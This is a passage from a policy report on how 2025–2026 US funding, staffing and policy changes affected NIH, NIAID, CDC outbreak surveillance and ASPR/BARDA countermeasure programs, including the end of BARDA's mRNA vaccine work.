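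NIH argued that many private foundations pay lower overhead rates and that more of its money should go directly to research. Some universities may well be inefficient, and a uniform rate is easier to understand than hundreds of negotiated ones. But universities can accept a foundation's lower rate partly because federal grants help pay for the laboratories. If NIH, the largest funder, also paid 15 percent, someone else would have to cover the remaining overhead.

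A district court permanently blocked NIH's proposed 15 percent cap on indirect cost rates in 2025. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld that decision on 6 January 2026 (Bourque, Merrill and colleagues, 2026, *The NIH-Proposed 15 Percent Indirect Cost Rate Cap Is Out*). Congress had already barred NIH from abandoning negotiated rates, through a condition attached to the agency's yearly funding, and HHS's own regulations also weighed against doing so. Judge Lipez wrote that "Congress went to great lengths" to prevent a uniform rate, as quoted by Law&Crime.

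The judges also considered the Supreme Court's August order. They concluded that a district court could hear this case because the universities and states were challenging a policy for all grants, including future ones, and not asking for payment on particular awards, according to Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026).

The administration did not appeal the NIH F&A rates case to the Supreme Court within the 90 days allowed and gave no explanation, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). Negotiated rates had not changed in 2025. In the 2026 spending law, Congress kept the negotiated rates and told NIH to explore the FAIR model, an alternative proposed by research associations, though not before 2027, according to STM's *NIH and most science agencies funded for FY2026*.

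The cap is therefore blocked and never took effect in a way that cut biosafety budgets, although universities may have held back spending while they waited for the courts. The administration proposed the cap again in its 2027 budget request. Temporary funding laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the condition blocking the cap should last at least until 11 December. In November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the protective language for 2027 as unsettled. If Congress dropped the condition, HHS would still have to change its own regulations to impose a cap.

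### NIAID drops biodefense as a program area

For decades NIAID divided its research into three areas: HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and all other infectious and immune diseases. In January 2026 its leaders announced that they would replace the three with two, infectious diseases and immunology. Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*, wrote that the change would allow broader research on the health problems most relevant to Americans today. Jeffery Taubenberger was then the institute's acting director, and Jay Bhattacharya is the director of NIH.

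In February, *Nature* obtained emails instructing NIAID staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages, according to a reprint in *Scientific American*. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, NIAID also wrote that it was replacing its three program areas with two new ones. The change formally demotes biodefense, which no longer has a program area of its own.

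About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget went to emerging diseases and biodefense, according to a summary of *Nature*'s report in XUNICEF News and Views' *Key US infectious diseases centre to drop pandemic preparation* (2026). That would be around $2.2 billion a year. The institute can still pay for work on Ebola or pandemic flu under the infectious disease heading, so how much it will cut isn't clear from the reorganization alone.

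The leaders argue that research which helps patients now also prepares the country for later threats. The argument has some merit, since scientists who understand how immune systems respond to familiar viruses have a head start on a new one. But NIAID (2026) describes its aim as addressing "the most impactful infectious diseases that Americans currently face." As a standard for choosing what to fund, this will always rank a virus that has not yet caused an outbreak low, however dangerous it might become. Nahid Bhadelia, an infectious disease physician at Boston University, said that the institute's loss of interest "doesn't make the issues go away," according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

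Some biodefense work is moving to the Pentagon. Under an agreement released in September 2026, NIH will transfer money to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), which will award contracts and grants for countermeasures against pandemic flu, emerging diseases and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* includes drugs, tests and protective equipment in its stated purpose but does not mention vaccines there. It also cites a law authorizing NIH to run a research program on virus families that could cause a pandemic, which is very similar to the antiviral centers' work. NIH therefore still has the legal authority to rebuild those centers.

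Texas Biomed, a research institute with high-containment laboratories, signed its own agreement with the department in July to develop and test countermeasures (Texas Biomed, 2026). The Pentagon could become a strong backer of such laboratories. But its first priority is protecting troops, and the NIAID agreement focuses on advanced development, so Pentagon support will not necessarily replace the early research that supplies candidates for development.

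The institute lacked stable leadership during this change. The administration removed its director, Jeanne Marrazzo, in March 2025, and other leaders were then made to move or asked to resign, according to UA.News' *John Powers III to become NIAID director*. Taubenberger stepped down as acting director in spring 2026. Bhattacharya told senators that the new mission needed new leaders and that the officials involved were still at NIH, according to HealthDay's *Acting NIAID chief steps down amid Ebola, hantavirus concerns* (2026).

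John Powers, who co-wrote the January article, took over the institute in June. In August he proposed abolishing its Division of Clinical Research and spreading the division's work across other offices, to match "Presidential priorities" and the revised mission, according to NIH's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). NIH (2026) made him permanent director on 16 November, and he will carry out a new strategic plan. The announcement of his appointment still lists support for responses to emerging threats among the institute's roles.

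### Awards that arrive late

Funding delays can cause a laboratory to lose money even if its grant isn't terminated. NPR found that in fiscal year 2025 NIH committed its funds about 44 days later than its 2021 to 2024 average. By early July 2026 it was 42 days behind. If NIH normally awarded $38 billion in grants evenly over the year, a 42-day delay would hold up more than $4 billion.

Part of the delay comes from a staff shortage. Jennifer Troyer, who ran grant operations at NIH's genome institute until she resigned at the end of 2025, told NPR that her office had gone from 11 grants specialists and two assistants to three specialists. "We did not have the person-time to put awards out the door," she said. Her account covers only one institute.

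Political review causes the rest. Awards that Troyer had signed were stopped because HHS, the White House or its budget office had flagged them. They sat in a stage called "Status 19," which awards used to pass through in minutes. She said about half of outgoing awards needed new wording in their titles, aims or summaries. Hiring more specialists would not fix this, because officials chose to add the review. HHS told NPR that institute directors make final funding decisions after weighing several factors, in line with longstanding practice. Troyer's account is hard to reconcile with that statement. She was in a position to know, though she had also left the agency unhappy with how it was working.

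NIH also renewed more of its existing grants late. About 0.7 percent of renewals came 90 or more days late from 2021 to 2024, compared with 3.9 percent in 2025 and 2.7 percent in 2026. Universities often lend a laboratory money for 90 days at most. Ryan Gutenkunst, a biologist at the University of Arizona, had begun planning whom to lay off by the time his renewal came through, two and a half months late.

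These figures cover all of NIH, so they can't show how many pathogen laboratories ran out of money. Most renewals still arrived within 90 days, and the delays were about the same in Republican and Democratic districts.

### New awards and new scientists

NIH made fewer new and competing renewal awards in 2025 than its average for 2020 to 2024, although its funding was about the same after inflation. The Congressional Research Service thinks a new policy on multiyear funding, in which NIH commits several years of a grant's money at the start, probably contributed.

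An institute with $10 million for new grants, each costing $500,000 a year for five years, can start 20 projects if it pays one year at a time. If it pays for all five years up front, it can start only four, at $2.5 million each. Those four laboratories would be safe from late renewals, and the institute would have more money free in later years, but 16 other teams would have to wait or give up. A fall in new awards is therefore partly a result of how NIH pays for grants. It should ease once the early years have passed, though that does little for researchers whose first applications failed in 2025.

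Young scientists also lost grants directly. Early career awards made up 20 percent, or about 139, of the 694 terminated grants in the *JAMA* study, according to AJMC's *NIH Grants Terminated Amid Trump Administration, Raising Concerns for US Research*. NPR found significant delays to many of the training grants that pay for students. Mariana Stern, a professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that more of her students were choosing industry over academic work. A student who joins a drug company may still help in a pandemic, so the country loses less than when a student leaves science or moves abroad. The evidence for these departures is mostly testimony from professors, which is much weaker than the data on awards and delays.

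President Trump signed an order in August 2025 giving political appointees more power to terminate grants, according to News From The States. In September 2026 the White House dropped a planned order that would have given it more control over NIH grants, after senior Senate appropriators objected, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026).

A broader proposed rule would give political appointees control over research funding across the government and restrict international collaboration. It had drawn nearly 500,000 public comments by late July (Song 2026, *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*). A network like CREID depends on laboratories in the countries where new viruses appear, so the rule could make it hard for a later NIH director to rebuild one.

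## CDC outbreak detection and forecasting

NIH's CREID network looked for new viruses abroad until it closed in 2025. Once a virus reaches the United States, finding it is mainly the job of CDC and the state health departments, which supply most of the data. In autumn 2026 CDC was still publishing sewage results and estimates of where infections were growing, so the 2025 layoffs had not shut the system down. But the sewage program had relied on leftover pandemic money, the forecasting center had lost most of its senior staff at least for a time, and some states had lost grants.

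### From a sample to a warning

Suppose an airline passenger brings home a new respiratory virus. CDC's program for testing international travelers might detect it if she gives a sample at the airport. Otherwise she may infect people in her city, and some of them will shed the virus into the sewers before they feel ill. Workers at the treatment plant collect a wastewater sample, and a state laboratory or a contractor measures how much genetic material it contains from a set list of viruses. The result goes to CDC's data platform, where analysts compare it with earlier readings.

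A few of the infected people will go to an emergency department. CDC collects data on these visits, and its forecasters use the data to estimate whether infections are growing. Another laboratory may sequence the virus from a patient's swab, reading its genetic code to identify it and see how it relates to known strains. If the evidence is strong enough, CDC warns doctors and the public. It published two advisories during the measles outbreak in the Southwest, according to its 2027 budget request, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*.

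Sewage testing can detect infections before anyone sees a doctor, but it gives early warning only if results are reported quickly. CDC updates its national figures every Friday with the previous week's data, according to its *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026), but the delay can be longer. The latest CDC sewage trend cited in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* (Ladyzhets, 2026) ran to 12 September, 11 days before the 23 September date of the estimates based on emergency departments.

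Congress funds some of these programs by name and others only through larger budget lines. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from CDC's budget tables. The lines for travelers and forecasting also fund other work.

| Program | What it contributes | FY2025 | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater surveillance | Early samples | No separate line | No separate line | No separate line |
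| Emergency-department data | Clinic records | No separate line | No separate line | No separate line |
| Traveler testing (in Travel and Port Health) | Samples at the border | 53.8 | 57.8 | 79.8 |
| Pathogen sequencing (Advanced Molecular Detection) | Identification | 40 | 43 | 66 |
| Forecasting center (in Data Modernization) | Analysis and forecasts | 230 | 215 | 280 |
| Preparedness grants to states | State capacity to respond | 735 | 735 | 350 |

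Staff losses are harder to trace because the available workforce figures, such as OPM's, cover CDC as a whole, not its individual programs. After the October 2025 layoffs, Karen Remley, a former CDC center director, said "We don't even know what the real numbers are," according to Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say*. A program's continuing output is therefore often the best available evidence of its condition.

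### Why an engineered pathogen is harder to spot

Most routine tests look for a short stretch of genetic code known to belong to a particular virus. If a pathogen lacks that stretch, because it is new or because someone has altered it, the test can come back negative while people fall ill. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. The UK Health Security Agency says its new sewage program, PRISM, could detect known threats, new variations on them and previously undetected pathogens from one sample.

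Sequencing alone isn't enough to recognize a new threat, though. Sewage contains many harmless microbes that are in no database, so an unfamiliar sequence is not alarming in itself. Software that compares samples with known threats could also miss a redesigned one, much as software that screens DNA orders missed some proteins that AI had altered. Analysts therefore need to look for anomalies, such as the same unfamiliar sequence suddenly appearing in several cities, or a genome that combines parts of unrelated viruses.

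Emergency-department data are useful because they don't depend on recognizing the pathogen. Ten patients with severe pneumonia and negative tests for every common virus would be a reason to investigate, whether the cause came from an animal market or a laboratory.

The administration accepts at least part of this reasoning. Its 2027 request includes $45 million more for Biothreat Radar, an initiative that combines traveler testing, metagenomic sequencing and AI analysis. CDC wrote that the initiative would cover biological threats "whether naturally occurring, accidental, or intentional."

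### Wastewater surveillance

CDC launched the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 to track COVID-19. The government put more than $500 million in pandemic relief money into it between 2021 and 2024, but Congress never gave it a regular budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). By June 2026 it had about 1,300 testing sites, representing 144 million people, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). By then it also tracked seasonal and avian flu, RSV, measles and mpox.

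Most of the sites belong to state programs, which CDC supports through a grant agreement for epidemiology and laboratory work. CDC also pays the health company Verily to test sites where states have weaker programs. Coverage is uneven because states decide how much monitoring to do. In June 2026 California had 80 sites reporting to CDC, while Louisiana and Mississippi each had fewer than five. Officials would be less likely to detect a pathogen early if it first spread in Mississippi than in California.

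In a letter asking Congress for new funding, the American Society for Microbiology warned that CDC had spent its pandemic money for sewage testing and would have nothing to sustain the national program after 30 September 2026. The program continued, and CDC, which had planned to extend Verily's contract to 14 September, awarded the company a new one on 28 September. The changeover interrupted data from about 200 sites, roughly 15 percent of the network, and CDC still had a notice about the gap on its website on 9 October. CDC must have found money for at least the contract, but it did not give the source in the notice.

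The Sick Times asked 14 state health departments about their budgets, and eight replied. Colorado, Massachusetts, Utah and Washington said they had full funding through July 2027, and Ohio had enough until July 2029. Most said the money came entirely from CDC grants, so several programs could shrink in the second half of 2027 unless Congress acts. New York may cut sites or sample less often, partly because funding is uncertain and partly because it wants to replace its emergency program with a cheaper, routine one.

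The society asked for at least $120 million in 2027, or about 35 cents per American. RAND has estimated that the system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. That estimate depends on a pandemic happening and on officials acting on the warning, but the cost is so small that the spending would be justified even if the estimate were much too high.

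Few people in Washington openly oppose the wastewater testing program. Senators Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the PREDICT Act in March 2026 to expand it, and Kennedy told Scott that more sewage testing was "very personally important to me." By 1 December, days after the country lost its measles elimination status, a bipartisan group of lawmakers was backing legislation to strengthen monitoring, according to The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026). Yet the president's budget request includes no line for the program, and a House draft encourages CDC to continue the work without specifying an amount. The SEWER Act, a House bill, would set funding at $150 million a year through 2030.

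Scientists are still getting useful results from the wastewater surveillance system. When the COVID-19 variant BA.3.2 reached the United States in late 2025, researchers found it in sewage in about 20 states before anyone identified a patient, according to Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri. Publishing results takes longer. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) describes how sewage testing identified a measles case in Wisconsin in February 2026, but CDC did not publish the report until 16 July. State officials did not have to wait for the report, but laboratories elsewhere had to wait for it if they wanted to copy the method.

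CDC has also changed what counts as a high reading. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* reports that CDC raised most of its COVID-19 thresholds in August 2025 and all of them in August 2026, without telling the public in advance. The threshold for "high" activity rose by more than 75 percent between 2024 and 2026, to 7.9. This implies an earlier threshold of about 4.5, so a reading of 6 would have counted as high in 2024 but counts as moderate today. Truthout's piece is an opinion article, and CDC gave technical reasons for the revisions, which also changed how it calculates the readings. But a comparison with a separate network, WastewaterSCAN, also suggests that CDC's labels have become less cautious. In September 2026, WastewaterSCAN rated national COVID-19 levels "high" while CDC rated them "low."

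The new labels don't remove any data, and outside analysts can still download the figures and apply their own thresholds. They matter mostly where a local health department or hospital takes precautions when the category changes. The relabeling was a choice about warnings, so more money or staff would not reverse it.

The sewage program is best classified as weakened by lost resources, although the 2025 layoffs were not the main cause. Its pandemic funding was always temporary, and Congress and two administrations did not replace it. The network was still largely intact in late 2026.

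### Emergency-department data and the forecasting center

The Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which CDC set up during the pandemic, uses data on emergency visits to estimate how fast a disease is spreading. Its main measure is the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If it is 1.2, then 100 infections lead to 120 in the next round and about 250 in the fifth, while at 0.9 they fall to about 59 by the fifth. A small difference in the estimate matters a great deal to a hospital planning for the next month.

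In October 2025 the center lost most or all of its senior staff in the shutdown layoffs, according to Newser's summary of press reports, *Administration Lays Off 1K at CDC, Including Measles Teams*. CDC withdrew around 700 layoff notices that weekend, and HHS said employees who received "incorrect" notices "were never separated" from the agency, according to BioSpace's *Chaos at CDC Continues as Hundreds Fired, Rehired*. The law that ended the shutdown later voided the remaining 600 or so.

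The forecasters officially got their jobs back, but it is less certain that all of them returned, since experienced disease modelers can find work elsewhere and had reason to expect more layoffs. Nobody has published a count of the center's staff before and after the layoffs.

The center continued to publish estimates, and as of 23 September 2026 it estimated that COVID-19 infections were growing or probably growing in 14 states, declining or probably declining in five, and steady in 18, according to Ladyzhets. An office can produce weekly estimates of current trends with fewer people than it would need in an emergency, so these figures don't show whether the center could quickly build a model for an unfamiliar pathogen, when it would have little data and rely more on the judgment of senior staff.

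The 2027 request would fold the center's funding into CDC's wider data modernization program and raise the combined total from $215 million in 2026 to $280 million, according to NACCHO, which represents local health departments. The 2026 total was $15 million less than the year before. The merger makes some sense because forecasting depends on good data systems, but it would also make it harder for Congress to notice if money moved from forecasting to computer systems.

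The center lost resources in October 2025, which weakened it, and it has since been at least partly restored. Judging by its output, the emergency-department program is in a better position. Jennifer Layden, who ran CDC's data office, left in August 2025, but forecasters were still receiving the data a year later. There is too little evidence to classify that program as weakened.

### Traveler testing and pathogen sequencing

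Scientists used the traveler program together with sewage testing to work out where BA.3.2 was spreading. Testing travelers helps CDC see which viruses are present in countries that sequence few samples or don't share their results. This matters more now that NIH has closed its overseas network.

CDC's port health officers, who look for travelers who may be carrying dangerous infections, were already overstretched before the cuts. After the dismissals of February 2025, three of the 20 port health stations had no CDC staff and half had no officer in charge, according to a CDC employee who spoke to NPR (2025). A swab program may find new variants among travelers, but it can't replace the officers who deal with very sick passengers.

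Congress created the sequencing program, Advanced Molecular Detection, in fiscal year 2014 to bring modern sequencing and data analysis into public health, in response to what its supporters describe as a widening technological gap. In February 2025, state laboratories lost some of the people who knew how to use the equipment. CDC had a fellowship that recruited a small number of scientists with doctorates each year and placed several in state or local health departments. At least 16 of its 24 fellows lost their jobs, according to Scientific American's *Trump's CDC Firings Will Gut Public Health*. The fellows had trained local staff to run tests safely and analyzed samples to find the cause of an illness, and one said they could no longer be a resource for these labs.

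Congress, however, increased 2026 funding for sequencing by $3 million and for port health by $4 million. For 2027, the administration requested another $23 million for sequencing and $22 million for port health, which together make up the $45 million for Biothreat Radar. Scientific societies and companies want much more. In a letter published by AIBS, an association of biologists, they requested $175 million for sequencing alone, though many of the signatories would benefit from a larger program. The administration's smaller increase can't take effect under the temporary funding law, so CDC has a plan for detecting unknown pathogens but lacks most of the new money for it.

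Both programs fit the "weakened" category in early 2025 because they lost staff but kept their mandates. Their budgets have grown slightly since then. Signs of recovery would be staffed port stations and trained people in state laboratories, but there are no public figures on either for late 2026.

### Grants to the states

In March 2025 HHS began canceling pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, saying the pandemic was over. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the cancellations for those states only.

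The administration cut CDC's grants by 40 percent, or about $5.8 billion, according to NPR's *Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system* (2026). Those figures imply that the grants had totaled about $14.5 billion. CDC's regular programs cost only $6.7 billion a year, so the total must include other money, such as the pandemic grants. Some of that money would have run out anyway, but the cancellations took it away sooner than the states had planned for.

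The loss affected states very differently. Michigan won in court, and its health department told NPR that disease surveillance and investigations could continue for now. Kentucky said its food safety staff had shrunk by 30 to 50 percent. Ohio said staffing cuts had not affected its response to the summer's outbreak of Cyclospora, an intestinal parasite. These accounts concern food safety, so they are only indirect evidence of how the cuts affected work on respiratory viruses or biological attacks, although a small health department may rely on the same few investigators for all three.

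CDC also reduced its own food surveillance. Its FoodNet system, which covers about 54 million people in ten states, had actively tracked eight infections. In July 2025 CDC cut the list to two, *Salmonella* and one group of *E. coli*, according to *CDC slashed food safety surveillance*, which summarizes an NBC News report. CDC's stated reason, in talking points for Connecticut's health department, was that funding had not kept pace with the work. The 2027 budget request would add $33 million for food safety, partly to strengthen FoodNet.

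The canceled grants also count as ended by policy, and as restored in states where a court order preserved the funding. They had supported far more work than the regular budget could. CDC's annual budget line for epidemiology and laboratory capacity, which shares its name with the agreement that funds state sewage testing, is $40 million, a third of what the microbiologists requested for sewage testing alone.

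### How well the cuts spared CDC's core mission

HHS presented its restructuring as a return to CDC's core mission of responding to outbreaks. The argument is reasonable, since CDC had taken on work in areas such as smoking, injuries and chronic disease, and an agency with limited money might detect outbreaks better if it did fewer other things. Jay Bhattacharya, who was both CDC's acting director and head of NIH, made the same case for the 2027 budget.

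The cuts did not fall mainly outside infectious disease, as they would have if the administration had followed this principle. The April 2025 layoffs removed a quarter of the staff of the center for HIV, viral hepatitis, sexually transmitted infections and tuberculosis, according to Emory University's school of public health. The October layoff notices went to the forecasting center, the leaders of the measles response and the office that publishes CDC's weekly outbreak reports. HHS withdrew many of them as mistakes, which suggests that officials had not targeted outbreak work but had taken too little care to protect it. The earlier dismissals of port health officers and laboratory fellows are also hard to reconcile with a plan to concentrate on epidemics, because the government chose people largely by how recently it had hired them.

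The administration's later decisions are easier to defend. It renewed the sewage contract and asked for more money for sequencing and port health. In September 2026 CDC announced that it would merge its flu and coronavirus divisions, a change planned since the Biden administration, and said it would not cut staff, according to CIDRAP's *CDC merges its flu, COVID divisions to ‘strengthen operational efficiency’*. Layden expects the merger to make surveillance more efficient. Demetre Daskalakis, who once ran the center that contains both divisions, thought the timing was poor because the respiratory virus season was about to begin.

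Bird flu surveillance also continued through 2025. From March 2024 to December 2025, CDC and the states monitored more than 21,000 people exposed to infected animals and tested more than 990 of them. Public health laboratories used CDC tests that could detect bird flu on over 223,000 specimens. This national flu surveillance found only six of the country's 71 recorded human cases. State and local staff presumably found most of the others by monitoring people they knew had been exposed.

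The 2027 budget request would add $45 million for Biothreat Radar but cut the main preparedness grant to states by $385 million, to less than half its current level. Better sensors might identify a new virus sooner, but state health departments would still need staff to find out who had caught it.

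## ASPR and the supply of countermeasures

ASPR develops, buys and stores most of the vaccines, drugs and tests that the government keeps for outbreaks and other civilian emergencies. Congress slightly increased ASPR's main budget lines for this work in 2026. The largest known loss came from HHS's August 2025 decision to stop BARDA from starting any new work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies produced fastest during COVID-19.

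### From a threat list to a hospital

The Department of Homeland Security first formally determines which agents are material threats to the country. Its list of 17 threats includes anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. A group of agencies led by ASPR then decides which products the country needs and how many doses.

NIH pays for the early research. BARDA takes over the most promising candidates and pays companies for the late clinical trials and for scaling up production. According to ASPR, BARDA's support had led to 110 approvals, licenses and clearances from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. Companies seldom do this work without public money because many of the products have no commercial market (Alliance for Biosecurity, 2026). For example, few people buy an Ebola treatment when there is no outbreak.

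Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, therefore acts as the first customer. The Strategic National Stockpile later takes over the purchases and replaces doses as they expire. In an emergency it sends supplies to the states, whose health departments get them to hospitals. ASPR expected to move Inmazeb, an antibody treatment for Ebola, to the stockpile in fiscal year 2027, at a cost of about $100 million a year.

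BioShield works best for threats that the government already knows about. ASPR can spend the program's money only on countermeasures against agents that Homeland Security has formally determined to be threats, so it could not use the program to buy a drug against a newly designed virus until the department had acted. ASPR also wrote that BARDA's current funding does not allow it to buy products for emerging diseases in general.

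The approved Ebola vaccine and treatments cover only the Zaire species. When the Bundibugyo species caused an outbreak in 2026, BARDA had to plan to start developing products against it while people were already ill.

AI could make this problem worse by widening the range of agents that an attacker might use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, RAND concluded that attackers have a significant advantage because they can try repeatedly while the authorities have to be ready for every threat. Governments cannot stock a separate drug for each possible pathogen, but they can prepare drugs that work against many viruses or develop "platforms," production methods that a company can quickly redirect to a new target. One federal goal for pandemic flu is to have finished vaccine ready within 12 weeks of a pandemic declaration.

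### Staff and leadership at ASPR

Nobody has published a count of the people ASPR lost in 2025. HHS gave layoff figures for only four agencies when it announced its restructuring, according to MichBio's *The Department of Health and Human Services to Make Significant Workforce Cuts*. Those figures total 7,400, so about 2,600 of the planned 10,000 layoffs had to come from the rest of the department, which includes ASPR and its roughly 1,000 employees. The Rhode Island court order did not protect ASPR's staff.

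Losing even a few specialists could slow ASPR down, because much of its work is negotiating and supervising contracts with drug companies. In July 2026 ASPR wrote that BARDA would use its staffing money to strengthen its scientific and contracting workforce as its contracts grew in number and complexity.

The plan to put ASPR under CDC did not last. The plan had some logic, since CDC had run the stockpile until 2018 and still pays for much of the states' ability to distribute its contents. But the 2027 budget request re-established ASPR as a separate division of HHS, according to HFMA's *Highlights of the Administration’s FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary from an association of healthcare finance managers. It isn't clear how far the merger had gone. ASPR had its own budget and published under its own name in 2026, so the lasting effect was probably a year of uncertainty for its staff.

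ASPR also lacked a permanent leader. John Knox, its principal deputy, was running it on an interim basis in July 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. President Trump had nominated Sean Kaufman, an adviser at CDC, to lead it. Senators from both parties seemed concerned about Kaufman's vaccine-skeptic positions at his confirmation hearing on 15 July, according to CIDRAP's *‘Why would you repeat the damn lies?’*. The title quotes Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee that held the hearing.

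By October, Kaufman was running ASPR as principal deputy, the post Knox had held. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed him under that title in November, so the Senate had apparently not confirmed him. It listed Gary Disbrow as director of BARDA, which he also ran under Biden. This suggests more continuity there than at the top of ASPR.

Brian Mazanec, the head of ASPR's Center for Preparedness, left for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in early November. He had overseen emergency work on the 2026 hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division*. In *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026), ASPR also invited applications for the National Biodefense Science Board, a 13-member panel of outside advisers whose subjects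 include how advances in biotechnology and genetic engineering affect preparedness. The call doesn't give the number of empty seats.

With so little information on staffing, ASPR's overall workforce is best left unclassified. The changes to its programs are easier to judge.

### The end of BARDA's mRNA vaccine work

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for the body to make a fragment of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. To target a different virus, a manufacturer mostly has to change the instructions and can keep much of the production process. Making an older whole-virus vaccine involves growing the virus and then weakening or killing it, which takes longer and requires strict containment if the virus is dangerous.

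HHS took its first major step against mRNA vaccines in May 2025. It revoked Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August it announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development. HHS said the decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million.

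The 22 projects were at different stages. BARDA terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from three other contracts, and rejected or canceled proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur and others that had not yet received awards. It also restructured joint projects with the Defense Department that involved AstraZeneca and Moderna, among others. Arcturus and Amplitude could finish their contracts, which were near completion, but BARDA would start nothing new. The $500 million therefore appears to include money that BARDA had not yet committed, and it overstates what companies lost from work already under way.

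According to HHS, Kennedy's reason was that mRNA vaccines did not protect people well enough against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He promised to move the money to "safer, broader vaccine platforms" that would keep working as viruses mutate. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one example.

He was partly right about infection. The COVID-19 vaccines became much less effective at preventing it as the virus changed, and their protection faded within months. Their protection against severe illness and death, which matters more in a pandemic, lasted longer. Paul Offit, who directs the Vaccine Education Center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong" and said it relied on false claims about safety, according to AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*. Peter Hotez, another vaccine scientist, acknowledged that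 every biotechnology has trade-offs but called mRNA a critical tool in pandemics.

The administration's alternative may turn out well. NIH has a whole-virus flu vaccine, BPL-1357, that gave nearly universal protection against a wide range of flu viruses in preclinical tests, according to ASPR, and it has completed an early human trial. A vaccine that protected against most flu strains would be better than one redesigned for each. But the protection result is preclinical. It also concerns a family of viruses that scientists already know well, so it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could make a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus.

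BARDA could have paid for whole-virus research and kept a smaller mRNA program as a backup. I think it was a mistake to stop all new mRNA projects instead, because speed is the main advantage of mRNA and the main thing the country would need against an engineered pathogen. HHS exempted other uses of mRNA in the department, and companies that sell mRNA vaccines still have factories and trained staff. But without government contracts, these companies have little reason to develop vaccines for diseases that have no paying customers.

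This part of BARDA's work counts as ended by policy. Congress did not cut BARDA's budget, and someone looking only at appropriations would conclude that vaccine development had grown slightly. HHS does not appear to have reversed the decision, though a later secretary could do so without new legislation. Rebuilding the projects would take longer, because companies would have to compete for new contracts and reassemble their teams.

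### What happened to hospital preparedness

The Hospital Preparedness Program went the other way. The administration asked Congress to end it in 2026, and Congress kept it at $240 million.

ASPR awards the money mainly to state health departments, which support regional groups of hospitals, ambulance services and public health agencies. The groups use it for planning and exercises, such as practicing how to move patients when one hospital is full. The amount a hospital receives depends on its state and region, and many hospitals get shared training and equipment instead of a payment. If the states had divided the full $240 million enacted for these grants equally among the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals, each would have received about $40,000, less than half a typical nurse's salary.

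The program was small even before the administration tried to end it, and several years of inflation have reduced the value of its unchanged $240 million. Congress rejected the proposal to end the program, so its funding was not cut. The uncertainty may still have done some harm, because a hospital has less reason to hire a preparedness coordinator if the grant that pays the salary may end next year.

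The administration's 2027 request would again end the $240 million in hospital readiness grants, along with a $7 million regional disaster program, but keep $28 million for the National Special Pathogen System, according to ASPR. That system supports specialized centers that can safely treat a few very infectious patients, such as travelers who arrive with Ebola. But in an outbreak of an engineered respiratory virus, most patients would go to ordinary hospitals.

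### Stated need and available money

The law requires ASPR to give Congress a five-year countermeasures budget by 15 March each year. It delivered one in March 2024 and the next in July 2026. In the new one, ASPR and three other agencies estimated they would need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 through 2029. If funding stayed at the level the president requested for 2026, they would have about half that amount.

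| Agency or program | Estimated need, 2025–2029 ($ billions) | Money if funding stays at the 2026 request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including BioShield and pandemic flu | 37.1 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| NIH | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| CDC | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FDA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 66.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

The figure for the gap is a little too high, because Congress gave BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile about $675 million more for 2026 than the president had requested. If Congress kept funding at the enacted level through 2029, the gap would shrink by about $2 billion, to $31.5 billion.

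The stated need is also a professional estimate that ignores competing priorities, made by the agencies that would receive the money. BARDA's share rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. BARDA could not spend nearly eight times its budget well within a year, especially while it still needs more contracting officers.

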